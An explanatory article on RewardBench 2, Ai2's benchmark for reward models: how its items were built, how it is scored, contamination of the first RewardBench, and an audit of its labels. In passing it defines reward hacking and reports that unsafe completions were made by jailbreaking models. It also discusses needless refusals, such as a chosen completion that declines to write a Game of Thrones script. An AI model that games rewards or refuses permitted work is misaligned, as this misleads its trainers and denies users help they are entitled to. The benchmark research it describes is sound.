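# RewardBench 2: a benchmark for reward models built on unseen prompts

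## Reward models and the first RewardBench

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training or when a system picks one answer from several. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released it in June 2025 to succeed its March 2024 RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and on most of them a reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones. Ai2 designed much of it to address problems with the first benchmark.

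A reward model takes a prompt and a completion, which is a language model's answer to that prompt, and returns a number for how good the completion is. Developers want this number because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or well-judged answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The reward model learns from many such judgments to score text that no person has read. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Ai2 researcher Nathan Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives. Developers train the language model to earn high scores and hope that high scores and good answers go together.

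For some tasks, such as a sum or code that has to pass tests, a program can check the answer directly. In the review *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, Zhilin Wang (2025), who trains reward models, still expects them to stay in use. They cover qualities such as presentation, which have no checkable answer. Even in mathematics, a checking program can reject a correct answer because it fails to recognize "180 minutes" as "3 hours", while reward models tend to err the other way and accept wrong answers.

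### Training on preference pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. A person or another language model compares two completions of a prompt and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The developer then adds a small linear layer to a copy of an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score.

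To get from pairwise choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a completion is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, then for a prompt $x$ with chosen completion $y_c$ and rejected completion $y_r$:

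$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

Suppose the chosen completion scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The strengths are about 7.39 and 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same probability because only the difference enters the formula, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. This kind of training also compares only completions to the same prompt, so it doesn't fix how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. This is one reason benchmarks test whether a good completion outscores a bad one rather than whether it reaches a set score.

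Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \log\left(1 + e^{r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}\right)$$

In the example, the loss is about 0.31. If the model had scored the rejected completion 2.0 and the chosen one 1.0, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores and 0.02 for a pair the model gets right by four points, so training changes the model mostly in response to pairs it gets wrong or barely right.

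Other designs appear on the same leaderboards. Regression reward models learn to predict a rating, say from 1 to 5, for one completion at a time. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate or compare completions, with no extra training. Generative reward models also write a critique before they give a score, but they are trained for the task. According to Wang, only the plain scoring models are fast enough for common use inside reinforcement learning.

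A further kind comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a reward for each completion:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the trained model assigns to the completion, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the model assigned to it before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between two completions to the same prompt, which are the only comparisons this type of benchmark requires.

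### Two uses of the score

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N completions to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score (the argmax). With scores of 0.3, 1.9, 1.2 and −0.5, it returns the second completion. This improves answers without changing the language model, but it takes N times the computing at the moment of use. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used, though recent theoretical work has found it statistically suboptimal and vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model without doing better. The method is vulnerable because it picks the highest score, and with more completions, that score is more likely to be well above what the completion merits.

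Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores to change the language model, called the policy. The policy writes completions to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring completions more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for this step, limits how far a single update can move the policy. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because a reward model's scores are less reliable on text unlike its training data. Unlike best-of-N sampling, which depends only on which completion scores highest, PPO also depends on the sizes of the scores, and it uses them over many updates on text from a policy that keeps changing.

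### The first RewardBench

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of the datasets they also used for training. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) criticized this practice in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, which introduced RewardBench. Annotators disagree so often in those datasets that accuracy levels off between 60 and 70%, they wrote, and several newer preference datasets had no test portion at all. Wang adds that the best way to do well on a held-out test was to overfit the training set that came with it.

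RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, which Ai2 filtered from 5,123. Each comes with one chosen and one rejected completion. A reward model scores the two separately and is correct if the chosen one scores higher, so random guessing gives 50%. The prompts fall into four sections, and nearly all of the prompts come from earlier evaluations.

Chat (358 prompts) uses AlpacaEval and MT Bench, two popular tests of open-ended conversation, and mostly pairs a strong model's answer with a clearly weaker one. Chat Hard (456) uses MT Bench answers that are closer in quality and adds trick items from LLMBar, a dataset designed to fool LLM judges. In many of these items, the rejected completion reads well but responds to a slightly different request. Safety (740) includes prompts where the right completion is a refusal, and 250 others where it is a normal answer to a harmless question that contains an alarming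 word. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and reference solutions to math problems with a model's faulty ones.

A fifth component, Prior Sets, covers the older test sets, with some 17,000 items. It counts for half as much as each of the other sections, because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined, and because developers could raise their scores on it by training on the matching training data. The overall score is then

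$$\frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, the best open model in the ranking that Lambert and colleagues published, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2, 97.3 and 74.3 on the five parts, for an overall score of 89.0. Most of the top twenty models scored above 90 on Chat, so that part was nearly solved even then. Chat Hard separated the models far better, and several of the twenty scored not much above chance on it.

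### How the benchmark wore out

RewardBench became the leaderboard on which developers of reward models competed, and scores rose quickly. By Wang's account the best model went from 86% at launch in March 2024 to over 95% in December. (Wang describes the score as an average of the four main sections, without Prior Sets, so these figures may not be on the same scale as the 89.0 above.)

Every benchmark has some wrong labels, and a perfect reward model would be marked wrong on those items. Wang guesses that about 95% of RewardBench's labels are right. If so, further gains at the top are weak evidence of quality, and tuning for them is probably counterproductive. The figure is an experienced user's estimate, not a recount, but Wang's review gives specific reasons to doubt the labels. In the mathematics items, the chosen and rejected completions format the final answer differently, so a model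 can tell them apart without doing any mathematics. Lambert and colleagues describe the pairs as human-verified, but Wang notes that the labels in many Chat Hard subsets came from GPT-4. In late 2024, models trained on GPT-4's judgments performed differently on the GPT-4-labelled and human-labelled parts of that section, which suggests they had picked up GPT-4's stylistic habits.

Contamination made the top scores even harder to interpret. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese company Skywork AI, built a training set of only 80,000 preference pairs, and a reward model trained on it ranked first on RewardBench. They reported that their data also improved many other top-ranked models. Lambert then found that the set shared prompts with the benchmark and published the overlap in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

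Part of Skywork's data came from Magpie, a method in which a language model receives an empty chat template and writes a user's request. The model here was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, and some of the requests it wrote matched prompts in RewardBench. Lambert's best guess was that Meta had trained the model on some of those prompts and the model had reproduced them, though Lambert did not establish where each one had come from.

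Lambert's script looked for shared runs of at least seven words. It found 673 matches, against 2,985 prompts in the benchmark, and they were unevenly spread: 233 of the 447 mathematics prompts matched, and 297 of the 984 coding prompts. These figures probably overstate the contamination somewhat. Seven shared words can be a stock phrase, and the script searched six parts of the Skywork data separately, so it could count the same prompt more than once. A shared prompt also doesn't mean the model saw the benchmark's own pair of completions. Still, about half the mathematics prompts had matches, so nobody could tell how much of a high Reasoning score reflected skill.

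Lambert released a cleaned version of the data and added leaderboard warnings for models known to have trained on the original. Skywork also released a corrected version. Scores kept rising anyway. In July 2025, Wang reported in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that a new Skywork model had raised the record from 95.1% to 97.8%, above Wang's estimated ceiling. Skywork had not released that model's training data. Wang suspected that the developers had selected data to suit the benchmarks or that benchmark items had leaked into it, but could not determine this from outside.

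Ai2 has since frozen the leaderboard, with a notice that many of the top models trained on unintentionally contaminated, AI-generated data.

Reusing prompts caused another problem, which clean training data would not have fixed. AlpacaEval, MT Bench and the coding problems are also used to test finished language models. A developer who picks a reward model by its RewardBench score, trains a policy with it and then tests the policy on AlpacaEval has used some of the same prompts to choose the reward model and to test the policy, so the policy's score may be inflated.

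### The successor

Lambert gave a more general reason for a new version in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. He said that reward models had advanced, that their uses had become more varied, and that the first benchmark did not fully capture what people prefer in practice. Ai2 (2025) announced RewardBench 2 in its June newsletter, describing it as substantially harder and more closely correlated with results in actual use.

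Saumya Malik is the first author of *RewardBench 2*. Five of the other six authors, Nathan Lambert, Valentina Pyatkin, Jacob Morrison, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Noah A. Smith, had also worked on the first version. Malik and Sander Land had not. The paper came out as a preprint in June 2025 and appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The conference's own site lists it as *RewardEval*, with a nearly identical abstract that also calls the benchmark by that name. The dataset, the leaderboard and the proceedings entry all use "RewardBench 2".

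| | First RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,985, nearly all from existing evaluations | 1,865, most of them unpublished questions from real users |
| Completions per prompt | 1 chosen, 1 rejected | 1 chosen, 3 rejected; varying numbers of each in Ties |
| Random baseline | 50% | 25%, outside Ties |
| Domains | Chat, Chat Hard, Safety, Reasoning, plus Prior Sets | Factuality, Precise Instruction Following, Math, Safety, Focus, Ties |
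| Scoring | Share of pairs in which the chosen completion scores higher; Prior Sets at half weight | Share of prompts on which the chosen completion outscores all three rejected ones; a separate formula for Ties; plain average of the six domains |

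## How the 1,865 test items were made

Malik and colleagues collected a pool of prompts, sorted them by quality and topic, and generated right and wrong completions for each. They then removed items that failed domain-specific checks.

### Where the prompts come from

About 70% of the prompts are unreleased user queries from WildChat, a project that collects conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public. These make up all the prompts in Factuality, Precise Instruction Following, Math and Focus. The 450 Safety prompts derive from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Ai2 wrote the 102 Ties prompts with some help from AI models.

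To sort the queries, the team used QuRater, a model that rates the quality of text, and a classifier that gives each prompt a topic, and inspected the results by hand. It also compared the prompts with twenty widely used downstream evaluations, the tests that developers run on finished language models, and made sure that none overlapped. An initial set of about 3,000 prompts shrank to the final benchmark after more manual checking. (The paper gives the final number as 1,876 in one passage, but the six domains add up to 1,865.)

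"Unseen" means that a prompt was unpublished and absent from the common downstream evaluations when Ai2 built the benchmark. Using unseen prompts addresses two problems with the prompts in the first RewardBench, accidental contamination and reuse in tests of the finished language model. The label fits Safety less well because CoCoNot was already public in 2024.

The protection from using unseen prompts also weakened on the day of release, when Ai2 posted the prompts with their chosen and rejected completions. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang points out that the easiest way to game such a benchmark is to train on it. Developers can filter out training data that shares runs of words with the benchmark, but this misses paraphrased prompts, which any current language model can write. Wang suggests that some reward model benchmarks should keep their data private.

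Each item is single-turn, meaning it has one prompt and no earlier conversation. All the items are in English, which Wang lists as a drawback in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a reward model can judge the tenth reply in a long exchange or an answer in Spanish, even though most of the prompts come from real chats.

### Why the completions come from 20 models

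Earlier research had found that LLM judges favor their own writing, and Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models likewise favor text from the language model they were built on. They used 977 prompts left over from an early version of the benchmark, each with completions from eight language models. Reward models built on Tulu (Ai2's own series), Llama and Qwen scored every completion. Because reward models use different scales, the team converted each one's scores into a ranking of the eight completions and averaged the ranks over all prompts.

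Every reward model scored the same text, so differences in quality among the eight models' answers don't bias the comparison. Reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked completions from their own family higher than the other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the team separated the reward models by training data. Models trained on Ai2's Tulu preference data, which includes completions by a Tulu model, also ranked Tulu's completions higher than models trained on Skywork's data did.

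If all the chosen completions came from Llama, Llama-based reward models would have an unfair advantage. To avoid this, Ai2 drew on 20 models across the benchmark, using five to twelve for each domain except Ties. Mixing sources spreads the bias across the benchmark but doesn't remove it from any single item. GPT-4o is in the pools for all five of these domains, and the newest models in them date from late 2024, so the benchmark tests for mistakes typical of models that developers have since replaced.

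### Factuality: 475 items

Factuality tests whether a reward model detects false statements. The team sampled some completions normally and others with a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the user's question) telling the model to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each completion accurate or inaccurate, and the team grouped one accurate completion with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items where its choice differed from GPT-4o's label.

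In the paper's example, a user asks for the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One rejected completion invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. Another claims that each team in a Test match plays at least four innings, when a team can play at most two. Errors like these often appear deep inside long, otherwise sensible answers.

Requiring two judges to agree removes many doubtful labels, but not the ones that both judges get wrong. Claude's check confirms only that the chosen completion is the best of the four, so the other three could still be accurate enough. Wang found an item whose chosen completion omits the word "married", which the prompt requires, while rejected completions include it. Wang also warns that labels from LLMs may favor reward models that share the judges' preferences, as happened with the first RewardBench.

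Malik and colleagues chose to label accuracy because they consider preferences too subjective, and judging whether a statement is true does depend less on taste. But an answer can be accurate and still not do what the user asked, as in Wang's example. One item can't show how common this problem is.

The deliberately induced errors are a more serious weakness. The team built versions of this domain with only natural errors, only induced errors, and both. Natural errors were hardest for reward models to detect, but there were too few to fill the domain. The team therefore used 213 natural and 269 induced cases, a total slightly above the final item count. As a result, more than half of Factuality tests for the easier, induced errors, although a policy in training makes natural ones.

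The team also tried taking all four completions in an item from the same model. This didn't make the items clearly harder or easier, and scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85, so the team drew completions at random from the whole pool.

### Precise Instruction Following: 160 items

Each prompt in this domain has an extra constraint that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u". The constraints come from IFEval-OOD, a newer test of instruction following, and the team made sure by hand that each one suited its prompt. A rule about variable names, for instance, makes sense only for a coding question. Of the four completions for each prompt, only one satisfies the constraint.

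In the paper's example, the prompt is a request for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All the completions give much the same explanation, tracing the word to the Greek *politikos*. The chosen one has an emoji after every sentence, while the rejected ones leave some out.

Here all four completions come from the same model, because each must both answer the prompt well and follow a constraint. If a strong model wrote a good answer that broke the constraint and a weak model wrote a poor one that followed it, neither would be clearly better. Using one model keeps the general quality roughly equal, so the better completion is the one that follows the constraint. For the same reason, the team dropped constraints that make the answer itself worse, such as requiring each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

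Wang calls this domain "unnecessarily challenging" because people rarely need such strict constraints in practice. Wang also criticizes two other benchmarks on the grounds that developers don't need a reward model when they can use a program to verify answers during training. That criticism applies here too, but a reward model that ignores an explicit instruction is still a worse judge of answers in general.

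### Math: 183 items

The Math prompts range from school geometry to college calculus and chemistry. Eight models, some specialized in mathematics, each wrote five completions per prompt, and the most common final answer became the reference. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then judged whether each completion matched the reference, because exact matching misses correct answers in other units or wording. The team combined one correct completion with three incorrect ones and checked every item by hand, since the automatic grading made mistakes.

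One prompt gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The chosen completion says it is acute and scalene. All three rejected completions call it obtuse, and one of them states that 80° is greater than 90°.

### Safety: 450 items

For Safety, the team adapted CoCoNot's categories and its rubrics, which describe a proper response to each kind of request. GPT-4o graded completions from twelve models against the rubrics. Each item has one completion that properly declines, sometimes only in part, and three that comply. Recent models mostly declined as the rubrics required, so the team obtained bad completions by adding models with weak safety training, such as dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b, and by jailbreaking others with system prompts.

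The team also left out four of CoCoNot's categories because developers still disagree about them: subjective questions, requests beyond a model's input or output formats, underspecified questions, and requests that treat the model as human. Some of the remaining items are also open to dispute. In the paper's example, a user wants a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen completion declines and mentions the risk of infection, while the rejected ones explain how to build it. Many people would prefer a guide with good hygiene advice.

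The correct answer in RewardBench 2's Safety domain is always a refusal, so a reward model that scores refusals too highly loses no points there. The first RewardBench included harmless prompts to catch this fault, but the new Safety domain has no equivalent.

### Focus: 495 items

Focus tests whether a reward model can tell an answer to the user's question from an answer to a similar question. A language model slightly rewrites the prompt, and other models answer the rewritten versions. Those answers become the rejected completions for the original prompt, and an ordinary answer to the original prompt is the chosen completion. The idea comes from LLMBar, which also supplied trick items for the first RewardBench.

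For example, a user asks about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected completions discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, their effects on the environment, and changes in American public opinion.

The team checked this method by hand but did not check each item, reasoning that the procedure itself determines which completion is right. The procedure does ensure that the rejected completions respond to a different prompt, but the chosen one may still be inaccurate, and a rewritten question can be so close to the original that its answer is correct for both.

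Ai2 also produced the wrong answers in Focus on purpose, by manipulating the prompt. These items and the induced cases in Factuality make up about two-fifths of the benchmark, not counting the jailbroken completions in Safety.

### Ties: 102 items

Ties items are questions with several equally good answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer over another. The team wrote these items by hand with AI assistance and checked them manually. The number of completions varies by item, and some have more than 30. Wang considers the idea innovative but the implementation cumbersome, partly because Ties requires its own scoring formula.

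### An audit of the labels

Sander Land, one of the benchmark's authors, later helped to audit it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared the labels of seven benchmarks with the answers of 114 models, and looked for items on which the stronger models tend to reject the official answer. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, in which the chance that model $m$ agrees with the label of item $i$ is

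$$P = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so the chance that a model agrees with the label runs from $c_i$ for very weak models to $d_i$ for very strong ones. That makes $d_i$ a test of the label. It should be close to 1 if the label is right and close to 0 if it is wrong, because better models should agree with a wrong label less often. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$, and flagged the item if $d_i = 0$ fit the models' answers better.

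| Domain | Ai2's check on the labels | Items audited | Flagged by Land and Bikel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Agreement of two LLM judges | 380 | 37 (10%) |
| Precise Instruction Following | Programs that test the constraint | 112 | 23 (21%) |
| Math | Majority vote, then every item by hand | 147 | 13 (9%) |
| Safety | GPT-4o with rubrics, plus manual checks | 328 | 24 (7%) |
| Focus | Manual check of the method only | 406 | 42 (10%) |

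The audit flagged 139 of 1,373 RewardBench 2 items, or about 10%. It flagged 86 of 2,126 items in the first RewardBench, or about 4%, which is close to Wang's guess that 5% of that benchmark's labels were wrong. Most of the difference comes from the first benchmark's code and mathematics items, almost none of which the audit flagged. The rates in its two chat sections were 13% and 10%, so by this measure RewardBench 2's labels are no cleaner.

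Not every flagged item is mislabelled. Across all seven benchmarks, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of flagged items to be mislabelled or debatable, against 3% of the rest, but it may make the same mistakes as the other strong models. The method also flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test written by experts, probably because strong models chose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel checked the most strongly flagged items by hand, including 63 from RewardBench 2. About half of the 20 from Factuality were mislabelled. In the others, the label was right or either answer was defensible.

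Precise Instruction Following has the highest rate, which is surprising because programs decided its labels. In one item, the prompt demands at least ten palindromes of five or more letters. The chosen completion has seven valid ones and a rejected completion has eight, so neither meets the constraint. Land and Bikel suspect that the checking program counted invalid words. In other cases the label was right, but the models preferred a more fluent answer that broke the rule. The 21% figure is rough because the audit covered only 112 items.

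Manual checking also missed at least one error in Math. The prompt is to solve an equation that contains both a lowercase $c$ and a capital $C$. The chosen completion confuses the two, while a rejected one handles them correctly. The judgments of every generative model in the audit differed from the label.

Land and Bikel found a chosen completion in the Safety domain that refuses, on copyright grounds, to write a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. They judged the refusal needless, because fan fiction is not a safety problem. Malik and colleagues write that they verified all of the Safety examples by hand, but Land and Bikel put the share at roughly half.

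The way Focus items are built can leave a rejected completion as good as the chosen one, or better. In one item, a user asks whether brain MRI scans ever involve dyes. The chosen completion stays on the subject but makes medical mistakes, while a rejected one is accurate but drifts to scans of the liver. Land and Bikel consider either choice defensible. In an LLMBar item from the first RewardBench, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The rejected completion gives far better advice than the chosen one, though it was apparently written for a question about warping.

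Wrong labels can also help identify reward models that have learned a benchmark's answers. On the preference benchmarks in the audit, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B agreed with flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. This fits Wang's suspicion that benchmark items had leaked into Skywork's data or that its developers had tuned for benchmarks. But the model might also share the labels' biases, and Land and Bikel could not tell which explanation was right without the training data.

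Wang had already found something similar with JudgeBench, another benchmark of this kind. When Wang deleted an irrelevant formatting instruction from 154 of its items, along with the matching text in the completions, the accuracy of Skywork's flagship V2 model fell by 13.6 points, while four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9. Neither result shows that any model was trained on RewardBench 2 itself, which had been public for only about a month when Skywork's V2 models appeared.

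## How models are scored and what they have scored

In every domain except Ties, a reward model earns a point for an item only if it scores the chosen completion above all three rejected ones. Best-of-4 accuracy is the share of items on which it does so. For example, a reward model that gives the chosen completion 2.1 and the rejected ones 1.7, 0.4 and 2.3 earns no point, because one rejected completion scored higher than the chosen one.

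A model that scores at random gets 25%, because each of the four completions is equally likely to have the highest score. This is higher than the 12.5% chance of winning three independent comparisons because all three use the same score for the chosen completion, and a score high enough to beat one rejected completion will probably beat the others too. Malik and colleagues wanted a lower baseline than the first RewardBench's 50% because it leaves more room for improvement. A model can also do worse than chance. As a control, the team trained some reward models on reversed preference labels, and the worst scored 6.1%.

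### Two ways to test an LLM judge

An LLM judge generates text and has no built-in score, so Ai2 tried two prompts. In the ranking version, the judge gets all four completions at once and picks the best. In the rating version, it gets one completion at a time and scores it from 1 to 10.

Judges often give several completions the same rating. If the chosen completion ties for the top rating, the judge gets 0.5 points for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. For example, a judge that rates the chosen completion 8 and the others 8, 5 and 3 gets 0.5. A judge that rates everything 7 scores 25%, the same as guessing.

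Ranking is the default in Ai2's public *RewardBench* code repository. Ties items always use ratings because some have more than 20 completions. For each judge, Malik and colleagues report whichever method gave the better result. This favors the judges slightly, since the higher of two noisy measurements tends to be a little too high. But the companies hosting these models may have filtered out some Safety requests, which could have lowered the judges' scores.

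### Scoring Ties

The score for a Ties item depends on two conditions. Every correct answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Take the question about a color of the rainbow, and suppose that a reward model produces these scores:

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Gap | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
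| Model A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Meets both conditions |
| Model B | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | Correct order, but prefers red too strongly |
| Model C | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | Scores brown above violet |

The gap is the lowest correct score minus the highest wrong score, and the spread is the highest correct score minus the lowest correct score. Both are differences between scores, so it doesn't matter if one reward model's scores run from −5 to 5 and another's from 0 to 100. The domain score is a weighted combination of the two conditions, but the paper doesn't give the weights.

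Coarse ratings can help an LLM judge here, although they lower its score elsewhere. If a judge gives every correct color a 10, the spread between its ratings of correct answers is zero.

### The overall score and its precision

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, scored 65.7 on Factuality, 55.3 on Precise Instruction Following, 81.1 on Math, 90.9 on Safety, 86.7 on Focus and 83.4 on Ties, for an overall score of 77.2.

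Because the domains differ in size, their items carry different weights. One of the 102 Ties items counts almost five times as much as one of the 495 Focus items. The small domains are also the least precise. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ items, the standard error, which is the typical error from having tested only that many items, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 40% accuracy on the 160 Precise Instruction Following items, the standard error is 3.9 points, so the 95% range runs from about 32% to 48%. At 90% accuracy on Focus, the standard error is only 1.3 points. For Gemini's overall score, the standard errors of the six domains combine to about 1.1 points, if Ties is treated as a simple accuracy. Comparisons between two models are usually somewhat more precise, because both answer the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong, but a lead of half a point is still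 little evidence that one model is better.

### The first results

These were some of the results in June 2025:

| Model | Overall | Focus | Safety | Ties | Factuality | Math | Precise Instruction Following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 77.2 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 83.4 | 65.7 | 81.1 | 55.3 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 37.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 86.2 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 41.9 |
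| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |
| Ai2's own Llama 3.1 70B reward model | 76.1 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 72.3 | 73.4 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 65.2 | 39.7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 66.5 | 76.6 | 82.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 41.9 |

The top eight models were within two points of each other, so their order was largely due to chance. Differences were clearer within individual domains. Trained reward models did best on Focus and Safety, and Gemini did best on Precise Instruction Following and Math. A stronger language model wasn't always a better judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7, almost ten points below the cheaper Gemini Flash.

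In Malik and colleagues' table, 14 of the 25 models score above 40% on Precise Instruction Following, although they write that leading models score below 40%.

Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. ArmoRM, the best open model in the first benchmark's original ranking, fell from 89.0 to 66.5. Ai2 also ran 17 of its own reward models on both benchmarks. Excluding three very weak models, scores fell by 15 to 27 points, with an average drop of 19.

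Part of this drop comes from the format. A model that wins 85% of single comparisons would win all three only 61% of the time if the comparisons were independent ($0.85^3$). They aren't, so the real figure would be higher, but normally still below 85%. The 20-point drop therefore doesn't measure how much harder the new prompts are.

RewardBench 2 ranked Ai2's 17 models in much the same order as the first RewardBench did. Scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.97, or about 0.90 without the three weak models. The correlation was lower for reward models from other developers, which Malik and colleagues see as a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench.

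### What raised scores in Ai2's own models

The team trained 120 reward models to find out what makes one score well, varying the starting language model, the preference data and the training settings. The two preference datasets were Ai2's Tulu mix, which has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork's smaller set. The table gives the overall score of the best model for each combination. Ai2 trained its Tulu 3 models in successive stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL).

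| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 66.2 | not reported | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | not reported | not reported | 76.1 |

Scores depended heavily on the starting model. The Tulu 8B models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, yet the Llama Instruct version scored at least four points higher with both datasets. A reward model built directly on the base model scored 64.9, lower than any of them. The evidence for this is fairly strong because the team ran most of its early tuning on Tulu 8B SFT, which gave that model more chances to score high.

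The two datasets helped in different domains. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 75.4 on Factuality when trained on Tulu data and 62.5 when trained on Skywork data. On Focus, it scored 76.2 with Tulu data and 92.3 with Skywork data. Combining the datasets gave the best average score for every starting model on which the team compared them.

Qwen gained the most from the combination, rising from 64.5 with Skywork data alone to 73.3. Most of that gain came from Ties, the smallest domain, where its score rose from 56.0 to 87.6, accounting for 5.3 of the 8.8 points. Malik and colleagues also point out that Qwen-based models beat even the 70B models on Math, but the margin, 71.6 to 69.9, is only about three items out of 183.

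Developers have usually trained reward models for one epoch, a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues compared one, two and three epochs in five setups. A second epoch raised the overall score in four of them, by 0.3 to 3.5 points, and lowered it in the one with the highest learning rate. A third epoch never improved on the second. The smaller gains could be noise, since two reward models with the same listed settings scored 72.9 and 71.9. Still, eight of the 18 best models were trained for two epochs, so the one-epoch limit seems too strict.

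### Scores since then

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in the revised paper, 84.1. Skywork's earlier model of the same size, also built on Llama 3.1, scored 73.1, so the improvement came from training rather than from a larger model. The newer model also agreed unusually often with suspect labels in Land and Bikel's audit, so some of the 11-point gain may not reflect better judgment.

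*Skill-RM* (2026), which proposes a new kind of LLM judge, lists the same 84.1 for the Skywork model. It lists much lower scores for two much larger reward models that reason before they score, 70.1 for RRM-32B and 71.0 for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B.

Such comparisons require care, because papers compute the score in different ways. *Skill-RM* also lists 82.3 for a system from *Auto-Rubric* (2025), in which the model Qwen3-32B judges completions using written criteria. That figure is the share of all 1,865 items the system got right, so the large domains count for more. The plain average of the system's six domain scores is 79.4, which puts it almost five points behind Skywork rather than two. Even this average may not be quite comparable, because *Auto-Rubric* seems to have scored Ties by counting correct items instead of using Ai2's weighted formula. Its Ties scores, 56.86 without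 the criteria and 82.35 with them, match exactly 58 and 84 correct items out of 102.

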